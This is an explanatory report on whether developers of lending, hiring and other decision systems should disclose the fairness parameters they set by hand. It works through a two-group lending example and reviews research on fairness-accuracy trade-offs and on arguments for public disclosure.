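# Should Developers Disclose the Fairness Parameters They Set by Hand?

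## What are fairness parameters, and how are they set by hand?

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or a visit from an investigator. This software often produces better results for some groups than for others, and its developers can adjust it to narrow the difference. This sometimes makes its predictions less accurate, though researchers dispute how often. A *fairness parameter* is a value or rule that people choose to set how much a system reduces differences between groups. It can be a number in a formula, a cut-off score, or a company's rule about how much accuracy it will give up.

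The data do not settle these parameters, so someone has to pick their values, which raises the question of whether developers should publish them. Another value would have led to different approvals, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from the letter which value the lender used. Specialists have seen little more than applicants have. US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly fifty years, yet *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) presents its 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors as the first empirical account of how lenders test their models for bias and reduce it.

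### Basic terms

A *decision system* is software whose score, ranking or recommendation affects a consequential decision about a person. Its *developer* is the organisation that builds or substantially modifies it, and its *deployer* is the organisation that uses it to make such decisions. A large bank may be both, but in hiring they are often separate companies. HireVue, which sells AI-scored video interviews and games to employers, explains in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) that it builds the scoring models while the employer makes the final decision. Employers can also have some competencies weighted more heavily than others, so both organisations make choices that affect the result.

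A *protected group* consists of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. *Accuracy*, in its simplest form, is the share of decisions that turn out correct. For a lender, that means approving someone who repays or refusing someone who would have defaulted. (A real lender can only estimate the second part, since refused applicants never get the chance to repay.)

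The *impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb for it called the four-fifths rule. According to HireVue, a ratio below four-fifths can count as evidence of "adverse impact".

### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and sorts them into three bands.

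| | High score | Medium score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants in group A | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Applicants in group B | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Share who repay, either group | 90% | 70% | 40% |

A lender that cares only about accuracy approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means everyone in the high and medium bands. That gives 800 approvals in group A and 600 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. Of the 1,400 people approved, 1,140 repay. Of the 600 refused, 360 would have defaulted. So 1,500 of the 2,000 decisions (75%) are correct.

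The lender can raise the ratio by approving some low scorers from group B. Each has a 40% chance of repaying, so each approval reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 (0.6 lost, 0.4 gained).

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High and medium scorers only | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 75.0% |
| Plus 40 low scorers from B | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | 74.6% |
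| Plus 200 low scorers from B | 800 | 800 | 1.00 | 73.0% |

This is a *trade-off*, in which the lender gives up something on one measure to gain on another. A worse way to reach parity would be to refuse 200 medium scorers from group A, which would leave 600 approvals in each group but lower accuracy to 71%. The three rules in the table lie on the *trade-off curve*, and this option lies below it. The curve is the set of best available combinations of accuracy and fairness, which the technical literature calls the Pareto frontier.

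So far "fairness" has meant *equal approval rates*, but it can be defined in other ways. *Equal error rates* require the system to make mistakes equally often for comparable people in each group. For instance, it might have to refuse the same share of those who would repay, or approve the same share of those who would default. *Calibration* requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in each group. The lender's scores are calibrated from the start, because a high scorer repays 90% of the time in either group.

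Equalizing approval rates, which calibration did not do, still leaves error rates unequal. Under the parity rule, the lender approves 89.2% of would-be repayers in group A and 87.5% in group B, but 53.8% of would-be defaulters in group A and 66.7% in group B. To approve repayers at the same rate in both groups, the lender would have to approve about 227 low scorers from B, which is more than parity in approvals requires. More generally, Wilms and Heitz (2026) point out in *Fairness vs Performance* that most fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time, so someone has to choose among them.

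### Where people make the choices

People developing a model choose, roughly in this order, the outcome to predict, the groups to compare, the fairness measure, any weights on the training data, any penalty in the training goal, the decision thresholds, and the model to release.

The choice of which outcome a model predicts is easy to overlook. In late 2016, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who built or managed predictive models for public bodies in five countries (*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, 2018). One, a modeller in a justice ministry, wanted to predict offending but had to use convictions as a stand-in. If courts convict members of some racial groups more readily, a model trained on convictions reproduces that difference. The modeller left race out of the inputs partly for this reason.

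The groups to compare are also a choice, even where a statute lists them. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested credit models for differences by race and sex, although the law covers other traits, because regulators seemed content with that. The fairness measure can be chosen too. Participants in the study *I think this is fair* (2025) could pick from a menu of group and individual measures, apply them to any feature they thought relevant, or define their own.

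A developer can also alter the training data. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One participant described two remedies for an overrepresented group in a dataset. The developer can discard some of the group's records, which the participant thought crude because those records may contain variation that the model needs. Or the developer can keep them all and give them less weight. The participant had doubts about this too, because adjusting the weights by hand starts from "an assumption that you know how to tune this thing". These weights apply to records in the data, whereas a penalty weight changes the training objective.

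After training, someone sets the score an application needs to succeed. They may set a different score for each group, though the legality of doing so is contested in the United States. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best available trade-offs always amount to group-specific thresholds on a person's probability of success, whether the developer intervenes in the data, the training or the final scores. In one of their examples, a training method with no access to the protected trait still applies different thresholds to the two groups. Two developers can therefore adjust quite different settings and reach the same decisions about the same people.

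Developers also choose which model to use. Models that are about equally accurate can differ widely in their effects on groups, a finding that *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) applies to lending. Most of the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed looked for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few built thousands of candidates and picked the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the original. Sometimes the deployer makes this choice. A contractor who built a risk score for knife crime told Veale and colleagues about making one model with the sensitive variables and one without, showing the police client how much predictive power the variables added, and letting the client decide. The contractor and the client had agreed on a target of about 75% accuracy before the modelling began.

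Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, reduce the value judgements behind such systems to six questions:

1. How does the decision-maker measure its own benefit?
2. How much does each outcome help or harm the person concerned?
3. Which groups should the comparison cover?
4. Which members of those groups have an equal claim: all applicants, say, or only those who would repay?
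5. What pattern should the benefits follow, such as equality between groups or the best possible result for the worst-off group?
6. How much should the decision-maker give up when fairness conflicts with its own benefit?

The lender in the example has answered most of these without discussion. It treats a bad loan and a missed good loan as equally costly, counts every approval as a benefit to the applicant, compares all applicants, and aims at equality. The assumption that every approval benefits the applicant is open to challenge. In their own loan example, Hertweck and colleagues value a repaid loan at +10 to the borrower, a default at −5, and a refusal at −1 if the borrower would have repaid. With those figures, approval is worth an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 to a low scorer in group B, against −0.4 for a refusal. But if a default does twice as much harm, approval is worth −2 on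 average, and the move to parity leaves the newly approved borrowers worse off than a refusal would have.

They offer no theory for the sixth question. They write that the answer expresses how strongly the people consulted feel about fairness and about the loss of benefit.

### Values set by hand and values learned from data

The penalty weight is the clearest case of a number that somebody simply enters. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, all of them on HireVue's staff, published a formula of this kind for hiring models:

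total cost = prediction error + α × size of coefficients + β × group differences

The coefficients determine how much each input counts towards a candidate's score. The α term keeps them small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the training data. For the β term, the computer squares the gap between each group's average predicted score and the overall average, then adds up the squares.

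Training then finds the coefficients that minimize the total cost. This study had 16,285 inputs, which were words and other features from the transcribed interviews of applicants for teaching jobs. Given the formula, the data determined the inputs' coefficients, but the researchers chose α and β themselves before training. For β, they advise trying 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, plotting the group differences against predictive power, and picking a value according to one's priorities. A program can run all the trials, but a person has to set those priorities.

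Setting β to zero removes the last term and gives back the ordinary model, with whatever group differences it has. A developer who has never heard of the penalty ends up with the same model as one who considered it and entered zero. Hertweck and colleagues argue more generally that people who leave such a question unanswered still answer it implicitly. In the lender's case, the implicit answer is an impact ratio of 0.75.

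Raising β narrows the score gap between groups much more when β is low than when it is already high. Rottman and colleagues found that raising β from 0 to 0.3 cut the gap between the average scores of Black and white applicants from 0.617 to 0.412 standard deviations, while raising β from 30 to 100 cut the gap only from 0.053 to 0.046. An outsider who learned that a vendor had more than tripled its fairness penalty would need to know the starting value to judge the effect. In its public statement, HireVue describes its interview models as "multipenalty optimized", the name of this method, but gives no value for β.

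### Why the penalty weight alone says little

The lender could use a penalty too. Suppose it instructs its software to minimise

error rate + λ × approval gap

where the approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. With no adjustment, the error rate is 0.25 and the gap is 0.20. Each low scorer approved from group B raises the error rate by 0.0001 and narrows the gap by 0.001. The approval lowers the total only if 0.001 × λ is greater than 0.0001, which means only if λ is greater than 0.1.

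The calculation is the same for every extra low scorer, from the first to the two-hundredth, so the software approves none of them when λ is below 0.1 and all 200, reaching parity, when λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every number of extra approvals from 0 to 200 gives the same total. Lenders with λ at 0.02 and 0.09 therefore make identical decisions, as do lenders with λ at 0.11 and 5, but raising λ from 0.09 to 0.11 adds 200 loans. No value of λ singles out the middle option, which has a ratio of 0.80. A lender that wants that result has to set a minimum ratio directly.

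The tipping point also depends on how the lender writes the formula. If the lender expresses the gap in percentage points (20 instead of 0.20), the jump comes at λ = 0.001. If the lender squares the gap, as Rottman and colleagues do with their group differences, there is no jump. The gap stays the same until λ passes 0.25, then shrinks gradually, reaching 0.10 at λ = 0.5. A reader who knows only that λ = 0.2 therefore can't tell whether the result is full parity or no adjustment.

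In experiments for *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers tuned the fairness settings of several existing training methods by hand. The settings differed so much in meaning and scale that "comparing them is not informative".

Lenders often express the choice instead as the amount of performance they will give up for a fairer model. According to Black and colleagues, they nearly always set this amount ad hoc. Staff responsible for the model's performance debate it with staff responsible for fair lending, and the business side makes the final decision. Firms also measure performance differently. Some use accuracy, some use statistics on how well the model separates good payers from bad, and some forecast the dollars lost. One interviewee recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in such a statistic as meaningful. Another asked why a firm that lets a model's performance fall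 by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

A tolerance is easier to interpret than λ, once the reader knows which measure it refers to. In the worked example, giving up one percentage point of accuracy allows 100 extra approvals in group B and raises the ratio to 0.875, and giving up two points achieves parity. If the modelling team accepts no loss, as some interviewees said theirs did, the ratio stays at 0.75.

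## What does a fairness choice cost in accuracy?

A developer can publish a trade-off only after calculating it, which is harder in practice than in the lender example. The lender's table gives exact trade-offs because the example supplies every applicant's chance of repaying. Real lenders have to estimate those chances from records that may be incomplete or biased.

### The trade-off curve

Take a set of models and measure how well each one predicts the same recorded outcome on the same data. One of them has the lowest error. A fairness requirement rules out some of the models. If the best one survives, the developer loses nothing. If not, the developer has to use one that can at most equal it. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, writes this as an inequality:

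lowest error among models that meet the requirement ≥ lowest error among all models

The trade-off curve shows the same comparison at each level of the fairness requirement. As the requirement tightens, the curve can only stay level or fall.

The lender's accuracy falls in a straight line from 75% to 73% at full parity, because every low scorer has the same 40% chance of repaying. Most real scores are finer than three bands. Approving someone with a 49% chance of repaying loses only 0.02 correct decisions on average, so 40 such approvals would lose less than one. The first steps towards equality therefore often reduce accuracy only slightly, while later steps reduce it more.

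### Early measurements

Researchers who measured the loss of accuracy on real data got very different results. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decision to jail defendants before trial. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data.

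The rule designed only for public safety detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Making the rule fairer under any of three definitions raised estimated violent crime.

| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the safety-only rule would release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
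| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that improving fairness caused almost no loss of accuracy in four other settings. These were mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador, and help for teachers whose crowdfunding appeals might fail. Each programme could reach only a limited number of cases, so the researchers measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that turned out to need help, and fairness by whether the programme reached the same share of those in need in each group. They set a separate cut-off for each group using data from one period and tested the cut-offs on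 data from a later period.

Before the adjustment, the disparities were large. In the Kansas programme, the models reached white people in need at a rate 50% higher than others. Afterwards the disparities shrank substantially, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but a small study can miss a real loss of accuracy, so the one-point figure is more useful. Whether one point is negligible is also a judgement. On El Salvador's list of 10,000 students, it would mean 100 places going to students who would have stayed in school anyway.

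Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity may explain their result. A programme that can help few people picks from the top of the ranking, where need is common in every group, so replacing a person from one group with a person from another lowers accuracy only slightly. The Salvadoran list covered about 3% of students, while the Florida rules detained 30% of defendants and the lender in the example approves 70% of applicants. The researchers expected accuracy to fall more where programmes select more people, or where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group, so a lender can't assume that their result applies to its loans.

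### Why the cost may be small, absent or unknown

**Many models perform about equally well.** Fazelpour defines the set of accurate models as all those whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If one of them also meets the fairness requirement, choosing it raises the error by no more than that margin. Suppose the lender builds a second model from bank-account records. It approves 760 people in group A and 640 in group B and, like the first, gets 1,500 decisions right. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84 with no loss of accuracy.

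Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that developers can usually find a less discriminatory model of this kind, even if finding the least discriminatory one is hard. But they have to search for it, and the search can fail. In the first Kansas experiment, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a large range of models and found significant disparities in all of them until they adjusted the cut-offs. Developers also choose how large a drop in accuracy to disregard. A lender that disregards a drop of half a percentage point can approve 40 extra low scorers and report no real loss of accuracy.

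**The system may be below the curve.** The inequality compares the best models with and without a requirement, and many systems in use are not the best available. For example, a lender that reached parity by refusing medium scorers from group A could gain two points of accuracy by approving low scorers from group B instead. Most of the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed searched for alternatives by removing one input at a time, so they had little way of knowing how far below the curve they were.

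Better data can improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) cites research finding that US credit scores are noisier for racial and ethnic minorities, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or less detailed. Richer records could help a lender find more people in those groups who would repay, which would raise both accuracy and approvals. New applicants also differ from past ones, so the inequality is not guaranteed to hold on next year's data, and a constrained model may do better there than the model that best fitted last year's data.

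**The recorded outcome may be biased.** Fazelpour describes a healthcare model that used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict spending well and still misjudge who was ill. Cofone argues that arrest records overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, because police arrest Black suspects more readily. The estimate of extra crime in Broward County used arrest as the recorded outcome, so part of that extra crime could reflect policing.

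How much this matters depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list some repaid loans in group B as defaults. If this error affects more than 10 in every 100 of the group's low scorers, their true repayment rate is above 50%, and approving them makes the lender's decisions more accurate. If it affects fewer, approving them still reduces accuracy, though by less than the lender would estimate from its records. Cofone accepts that a fairness adjustment can correct too little or too much.

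**The 40% figure has to be an estimate, because the lender has been refusing low scorers and has no repayment records for them.** Caro and Nelson describe three ways a lender can make this estimate: check how similar people repay other kinds of loan, check how its rejected applicants repay loans from competitors, or approve some applicants by lottery. The lottery is the most direct because the other two methods rely on loans with different terms, but it requires the lender to make loans it expects to lose money on.

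The Broward County figures have the same gap. Corbett-Davies and colleagues could include only defendants who were arrested for a violent crime within two years, or who spent two years free without such an arrest. No one knows what the others would have done if released.

### A 2026 test of six corrections

A small loss of accuracy can also mean that a correction did very little, or that it helped the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, September 2026) reports both outcomes in a study of early warning systems, which colleges buy to predict which new students will not finish their programmes. Advisers contact the students the system flags. The college sees the scores but can't change the vendor's model, so it can only adjust the results.

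The researchers couldn't experiment on a vendor's model, so they built their own from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario. They treated it as a black box and tested six published fairness corrections on 42,138 of the records. Before any correction, about 84% of the model's predictions were right.

Four of the corrections kept accuracy within half a point of that figure, and they mostly changed few predictions. Two of the four widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. Both treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so they adjusted predictions in favour of international students. But the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students, against 75.6% of domestic students. One correction raised the international figure to 95.6%. The other raised it only to 92.1% but cut the domestic figure to 71.3%.

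Another correction made the model recognise successful men and successful women at nearly the same rate, as intended, but accuracy fell to 79.3%. The study's published error rates imply that about 4,850 students were no longer flagged, and that roughly 3,400 of them did not finish. The dashboard would show near-equality between men and women, but advisers would fail to contact many more struggling students.

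The correction that reduced accuracy the most pushed the share of students predicted to succeed towards 50% in every group. When the researchers applied it to domestic and international students, accuracy fell to about 64%, again based on the published error rates. It also flagged more than half of all students. At that rate, each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

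McConvey and colleagues do not expect these exact figures to hold elsewhere, since they come from one college and a stand-in model. The researchers also don't know which students received help from the college's support programmes, so some recorded successes may be due to that help. All six corrections leave the model unchanged, so the study did not test what a vendor could achieve by retraining it.

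### Is the trade-off a myth?

Some writers call the trade-off mathematically unavoidable, while Cofone calls it a myth. They disagree less than it seems, because they hold different things fixed. Those who call it unavoidable fix the data, the recorded outcome, the accuracy measure and the set of available models, and start from the most accurate of those models. A fairness requirement then can't improve on that model's accuracy, and no experiment could show otherwise. Cofone fixes the purpose of the decision, such as finding people who will be good employees, and allows that the recorded outcome may be a poor guide to it. A fairness requirement can then serve that purpose better even as measured accuracy falls.

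Cofone accepts that a trade-off exists when three conditions hold together:

- the definition of fairness does not itself refer to accuracy;
- the recorded outcome closely tracks what the decision-maker wants to know;
- the recorded outcome is not biased.

When a credit model is built on reliable financial indicators, equalizing approval rates can increase defaults. The lender in this report's example is in much the same position.

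The condition about the definition of fairness looks mistaken. Cofone reasons that equal error rates can't conflict with accuracy, since error rates are a measure of accuracy. But a rule can make error rates equal without making them low. Approving repayers at the same rate in both groups takes about 227 extra approvals and loses the lender about 45 correct decisions, more than the 40 it loses by equalizing approval rates. The same conflict appears in real data. In Broward County, equalizing detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime raised estimated violent crime by 7%, and the Ontario correction that lowered accuracy by nearly five points was also equalizing a type of error.

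Cofone's other two conditions are sound, and they are the ones a developer would need to check. A developer who says that fairness would lower accuracy by two points may be right when accuracy is measured against the recorded outcome. But whether decisions would get worse depends on how good that record is.

### How certain is the lender's cost?

Raising the lender's impact ratio to 0.80 takes 40 extra approvals, which reduces the number of correct decisions by eight on average. Each new borrower has a 40% chance of repaying, so the lender expects 16 repayments and 24 defaults. Each repayment adds a correct decision, and each default removes one.

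The actual numbers will vary by chance. The standard deviation of the number of repayments is √(40 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.1. One more repayment also means one fewer default, so the net result moves by two, and its standard error is about 6. The result will usually fall between a loss of 20 correct decisions and a gain of 4. About one time in eight, the lender will lose nothing or come out ahead. (This assumes that borrowers default independently. A recession that hit many of them at once would widen the range.)

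Full parity has a clearer effect on accuracy. It requires 200 approvals, which reduce the number of correct decisions by 40 on average, with a standard error of about 14, so chance alone is unlikely to hide the loss.

These figures treat the 40% repayment rate as known. If the lender had estimated it from a lottery of 100 loans, the estimate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Including this uncertainty would raise the standard error for the 40 approvals from about 6 to about 7.

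Small groups make the problem worse. The Ontario test data included only 42 students whose gender was unknown or not recorded as male or female. One correction raised the share of this group's successful students who were correctly identified from 66.7% to 72.2%. Those percentages correspond to 12 and 13 students out of 18, so the improvement was one student. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should use statistical tests suited to the size of each group instead of comparing single figures with fixed thresholds. The tests would also show the smallest disparity detectable in the data.

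### What a statement of cost needs

The statement "Fairness costs us 0.4 points of accuracy" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the lender's choice, including the baseline for comparison. Approving 200 low scorers is two points less accurate than the lender's most accurate rule, but two points more accurate than reaching parity by refusing medium scorers.

The choice of *measure* can change the answer even more. Suppose a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns. The 40 extra approvals then reduce expected profit by about 5%, although they reduce accuracy by only 0.4 points. A reader also needs to know about the *data*: what outcome the lender recorded, over what period, and how it estimated whether the people it refused would have repaid. The *uncertainty* belongs next to the estimate, as in "a loss of 8 correct decisions in 2,000, with a standard error of about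 6".

The statement should also identify who bears the loss. Defaults hurt borrowers as well as the lender. Of the 40 people newly approved, about 16 repay their loans and about 24 default. Fazelpour warns that such defaults can damage borrowers' credit scores and widen the gap between groups, which the extra loans were meant to narrow.

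## Why might the public be owed an account of the choice?

A lender could work out everything in such a statement and show it to nobody outside the firm. Four main arguments support telling the public. People deserve reasons from those who hold power over them. Nobody can challenge a choice without knowing that someone made it. Developers may choose more carefully when others will see the result, and other developers could learn from what they publish. Some of these arguments require publication, but having a regulator read a confidential file would largely address others.

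### Reasons that people could accept

The argument from public justification comes from political philosophy:

1. Anyone who exercises serious power over other people owes them reasons they could reasonably accept.
2. A fairness parameter helps determine who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, so setting one is an exercise of such power.
3. The right value depends on moral judgements about which reasonable people disagree, so the data alone cannot supply the reasons.
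4. Whoever sets the value therefore owes the people affected an account of it.

The first premise is a version of *public reason*, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls developed for laws and political institutions. The idea is that citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, so the rules that bind them all should rest on considerations they can all recognise. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, want public institutions that use opaque models to explain the rules behind a model's use in terms that meet this standard.

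In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) describe what the account would contain. Under *design publicity*, a developer tells the public the system's goals and moral constraints, how the developer made them measurable, and how well the system achieves them. The developer also proves that the system applies the same rule to everyone. The developer has to name its definition of fairness and show how far it sacrificed one value for another.

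One example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor would have to disclose, for instance, that it treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. A security expert could then object that admitting a terrorist is far worse.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, also want designers to tell the public how they made their compromises. They propose that the rates at which a system wrongly turns people down may differ between groups by no more than, say, five percentage points. But they warn that in lending, such a limit could leave Black applicants at a disadvantage or favour them. The lender in the worked example could meet a five-point limit by approving either 147 or 307 extra low scorers from group B. With 147, it would still refuse would-be repayers more often in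 group B, while with 307 it would refuse them more often in group A. A reader learns little from the limit without also knowing which group is wrongly refused more often.

A value can satisfy the first premise even if people disagree about it, because public reason restricts the kind of reasons people may give and doesn't require everyone to agree on the result. Some people will reject a ratio of 0.80 because they think only parity is just, and others because they think lenders should ignore groups altogether. Drivers similarly disagree about whether a speed limit should be 60 or 70, yet they all accept that safety and travel time matter. Loi and colleagues ask only that developers state their reasons and expose them to criticism, so that the public can debate the choice and developers can revise it. The argument therefore supports publishing the value and the reasons for it, but it doesn't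 determine which value the lender should pick.

### Do private firms owe reasons too?

A benefits agency acts on the public's behalf, and a claimant cannot take their claim to a competitor. A bank, by contrast, can argue that voters have already decided, through discrimination law, what lenders owe applicants, and that it owes no further explanation if it obeys the law.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, answer that these laws give firms in credit, employment, housing and education the public task of carrying out the public's wish that their decisions not be arbitrary or biased. Outsiders can't see the trade-offs the firms make in doing so. Cofone and Strandburg leave open how far such duties should extend. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise applies the demand for understandable reasons to private bodies that exercise "public-facing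 power".

In its reply, the bank also assumes that the law has settled the matter. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, find that official frameworks in Europe and the United States require accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias together, but rarely specify which should be sacrificed when they conflict. A lender that picks a ratio of 0.80 over 0.75 is then making a decision that the legislature did not make. Still, a legislature may leave a matter open because it wants firms to decide, as it often does with prices.

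The argument is therefore weaker for firms than for the state, and its strength depends on whether applicants can go elsewhere. Competition helps applicants less if all lenders buy the same score. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that when many organisations build on one model, the same flawed inference can affect a person in both job applications and housing. Even where the argument is strong, the account might go to a regulator rather than the public. Loi and colleagues want to equip the public for debate, but they describe the standpoint of design publicity as that of society "or of a regulator on behalf of society".

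### Challenging a choice that nobody announced

The argument from contestability is that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and they can't challenge a choice if they don't know that anyone made it. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. A letter refusing a loan doesn't mention the fairness parameter, so on this argument the lender has to disclose it in some other way.

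The parameter can greatly change an applicant's chance of getting a loan. A low scorer in group B has no chance under the lender's unadjusted rule, a 10% chance when the lender approves 40 low scorers from the group, and a 50% chance at full parity. The usual explanation would leave this out. She might learn from it that another $5,000 of income would have got her the loan, which helps her satisfy the rule but doesn't explain why the lender uses it.

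Loi and colleagues add that such explanations can mislead. An applicant who learns that the decision would have been different for someone of another race might conclude that the lender discriminated, even though the developer used race to make error rates more equal.

However, learning the parameter may not help her to overturn the refusal. Huang and Grote distinguish between justifying a model as a whole and contesting a single decision, which requires information that gives the applicant a basis for demanding its reversal. A published ratio of 0.80 provides no such basis. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds of evidence that do:

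- the decision-maker had incorrect information about the person;
- it overlooked evidence that would have changed the decision;
- other models with equally good support reach a different conclusion about the person.

All three hold the decision-maker to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that setting a decision threshold is an ethical choice that people may challenge, but they do not address such challenges.

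Other proposals aim to help individuals without requiring developers to publish anything about the model's design. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to resubmit one's case with altered details and see whether the outcome changes. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, with a limited number of attempts. These tests might help an applicant more than a published ratio would, but they could easily miss the fairness parameter. A developer can apply a fairness penalty during training and still produce a model that has no input for race or sex, so the applicant would have no entry for either to alter.

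Disclosure can still help some individuals. The lender's equally accurate alternative, built from bank-account records, would approve at least 40 people in group B whom the original model refuses. These people arguably have the third kind of evidence on the list, but they can't use it unless they know the alternative exists.

People challenge rules as well as decisions, often through campaign groups or elected representatives. Someone can object that 0.80 is too low or too high without proving that the lender misjudged any particular applicant. Such challenges are this argument's strongest reason for publication, because nobody can say in advance who will want to object.

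### The Google proposal

In *The need for transparent demographic group trade-offs*, Google researchers Balashankar and Lees argue that a person should choose openly how to balance a system's accuracy for one group against its accuracy for another. Applicants for credit could then dispute the trade-off and the principle behind it.

Researchers trained many neural networks on the same data with different settings and recorded each network's accuracy for each group. They discarded a network if another was more accurate for at least one group and no less accurate for the others. An expert would then choose from the remaining networks using a stated principle.

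Their own principle is that every group should give up the same proportion of the best accuracy available to it. In German credit data, the best figure was 91% for older men and 73% for younger women. Equal sacrifice leads to 89% and 71.4%, each about 2.2% below the group's best. Strict equality would put both groups at 73%. Balashankar and Lees accept that either choice may be right in some contexts, as long as the developer makes it openly. (The figures are rough. The test set had only 200 people, and in a group of 40 an accuracy of 73% would have a standard error of about seven points.)

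The researchers report that their method raised overall accuracy by 9.5% and accuracy within groups by 9.6%, using the German data and a US census income dataset. They measured these gains against models trained under other fairness constraints, such as equal accuracy across groups, not against unconstrained models. Accuracy for some groups in the census data did exceed the unconstrained baseline, but that baseline was an average over many training runs, while the researchers could pick their method's best results from a wide search.

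The method also produced larger differences in accuracy between groups. In the census data, the gaps between each group's accuracy and the overall figure added up to 0.250 for the method, 0.199 for the unconstrained baseline and 0.167 for the model with the equality requirement. The accuracy gains came from relaxing equality and searching widely, so a developer could get the same gains without disclosing the trade-off. The experiment did not test what happens when applicants or experts see the trade-off, so the case for showing it to them has to rest on other grounds.

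### Making developers choose carefully

One such ground is that publication might improve the choice itself:

1. The developer pays for the search for a fairer model, while other people bear much of the harm if it doesn't search.
2. Outsiders usually can't tell from the decisions how hard the developer tried.
3. Developers will therefore tend to do too little, and some will claim to have done more than they did.
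4. A duty to publish the choice, with evidence, makes both harder.

Cofone and Strandburg develop the first three premises using the economics of principals and agents, in which an agent acts on someone else's behalf but has interests of its own. They point out that automation doesn't remove this problem. For example, Amazon trained a CV-screening system on its past hiring data, and the system put women at a disadvantage. Discretion had moved from the people who hired staff to the people who designed the system.

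A lender that reached parity by refusing medium scorers from group A could truthfully announce that it had reached parity. If it had to publish the alternatives it considered, it would either show the more accurate way to reach parity or reveal that it hadn't looked for one.

The evidence for the fourth premise is limited. Raman and colleagues, who write about general-purpose AI, treat disclosure as itself a fairness intervention. They argue that companies required to disclose their design decisions and the make-up of their data have to confront biases they might otherwise miss. They cite "a handful of examples" in which companies changed their practices to avoid bad publicity, regulators or lawsuits. The examples they describe involve audits rather than developers publishing their own parameters. They also warn that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability if people lack the context to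 understand it or any means of redress.

A more serious objection is that developers may improve only what they publish. Cofone and Strandburg themselves expect agents to put too much effort into preventing the errors people notice and too little into preventing the rest. A lender that publishes only its impact ratio can raise that ratio by approving 40 low scorers without disclosing that about 24 of them will default. Publicity may also push a firm towards the value that attracts the least criticism. Bambauer and Zarsky borrow the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term "taboo trade-offs" for choices that will anger some group whatever the outcome.

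Publishing the costs and error rates alongside the ratio would reduce the first problem. Cofone and Strandburg propose doing this in stages, with developers first disclosing error rates and outcomes for each group. Large disparities would then create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the developer could rebut. The fear of criticism is harder to remove and is one reason to prefer an expert reader.

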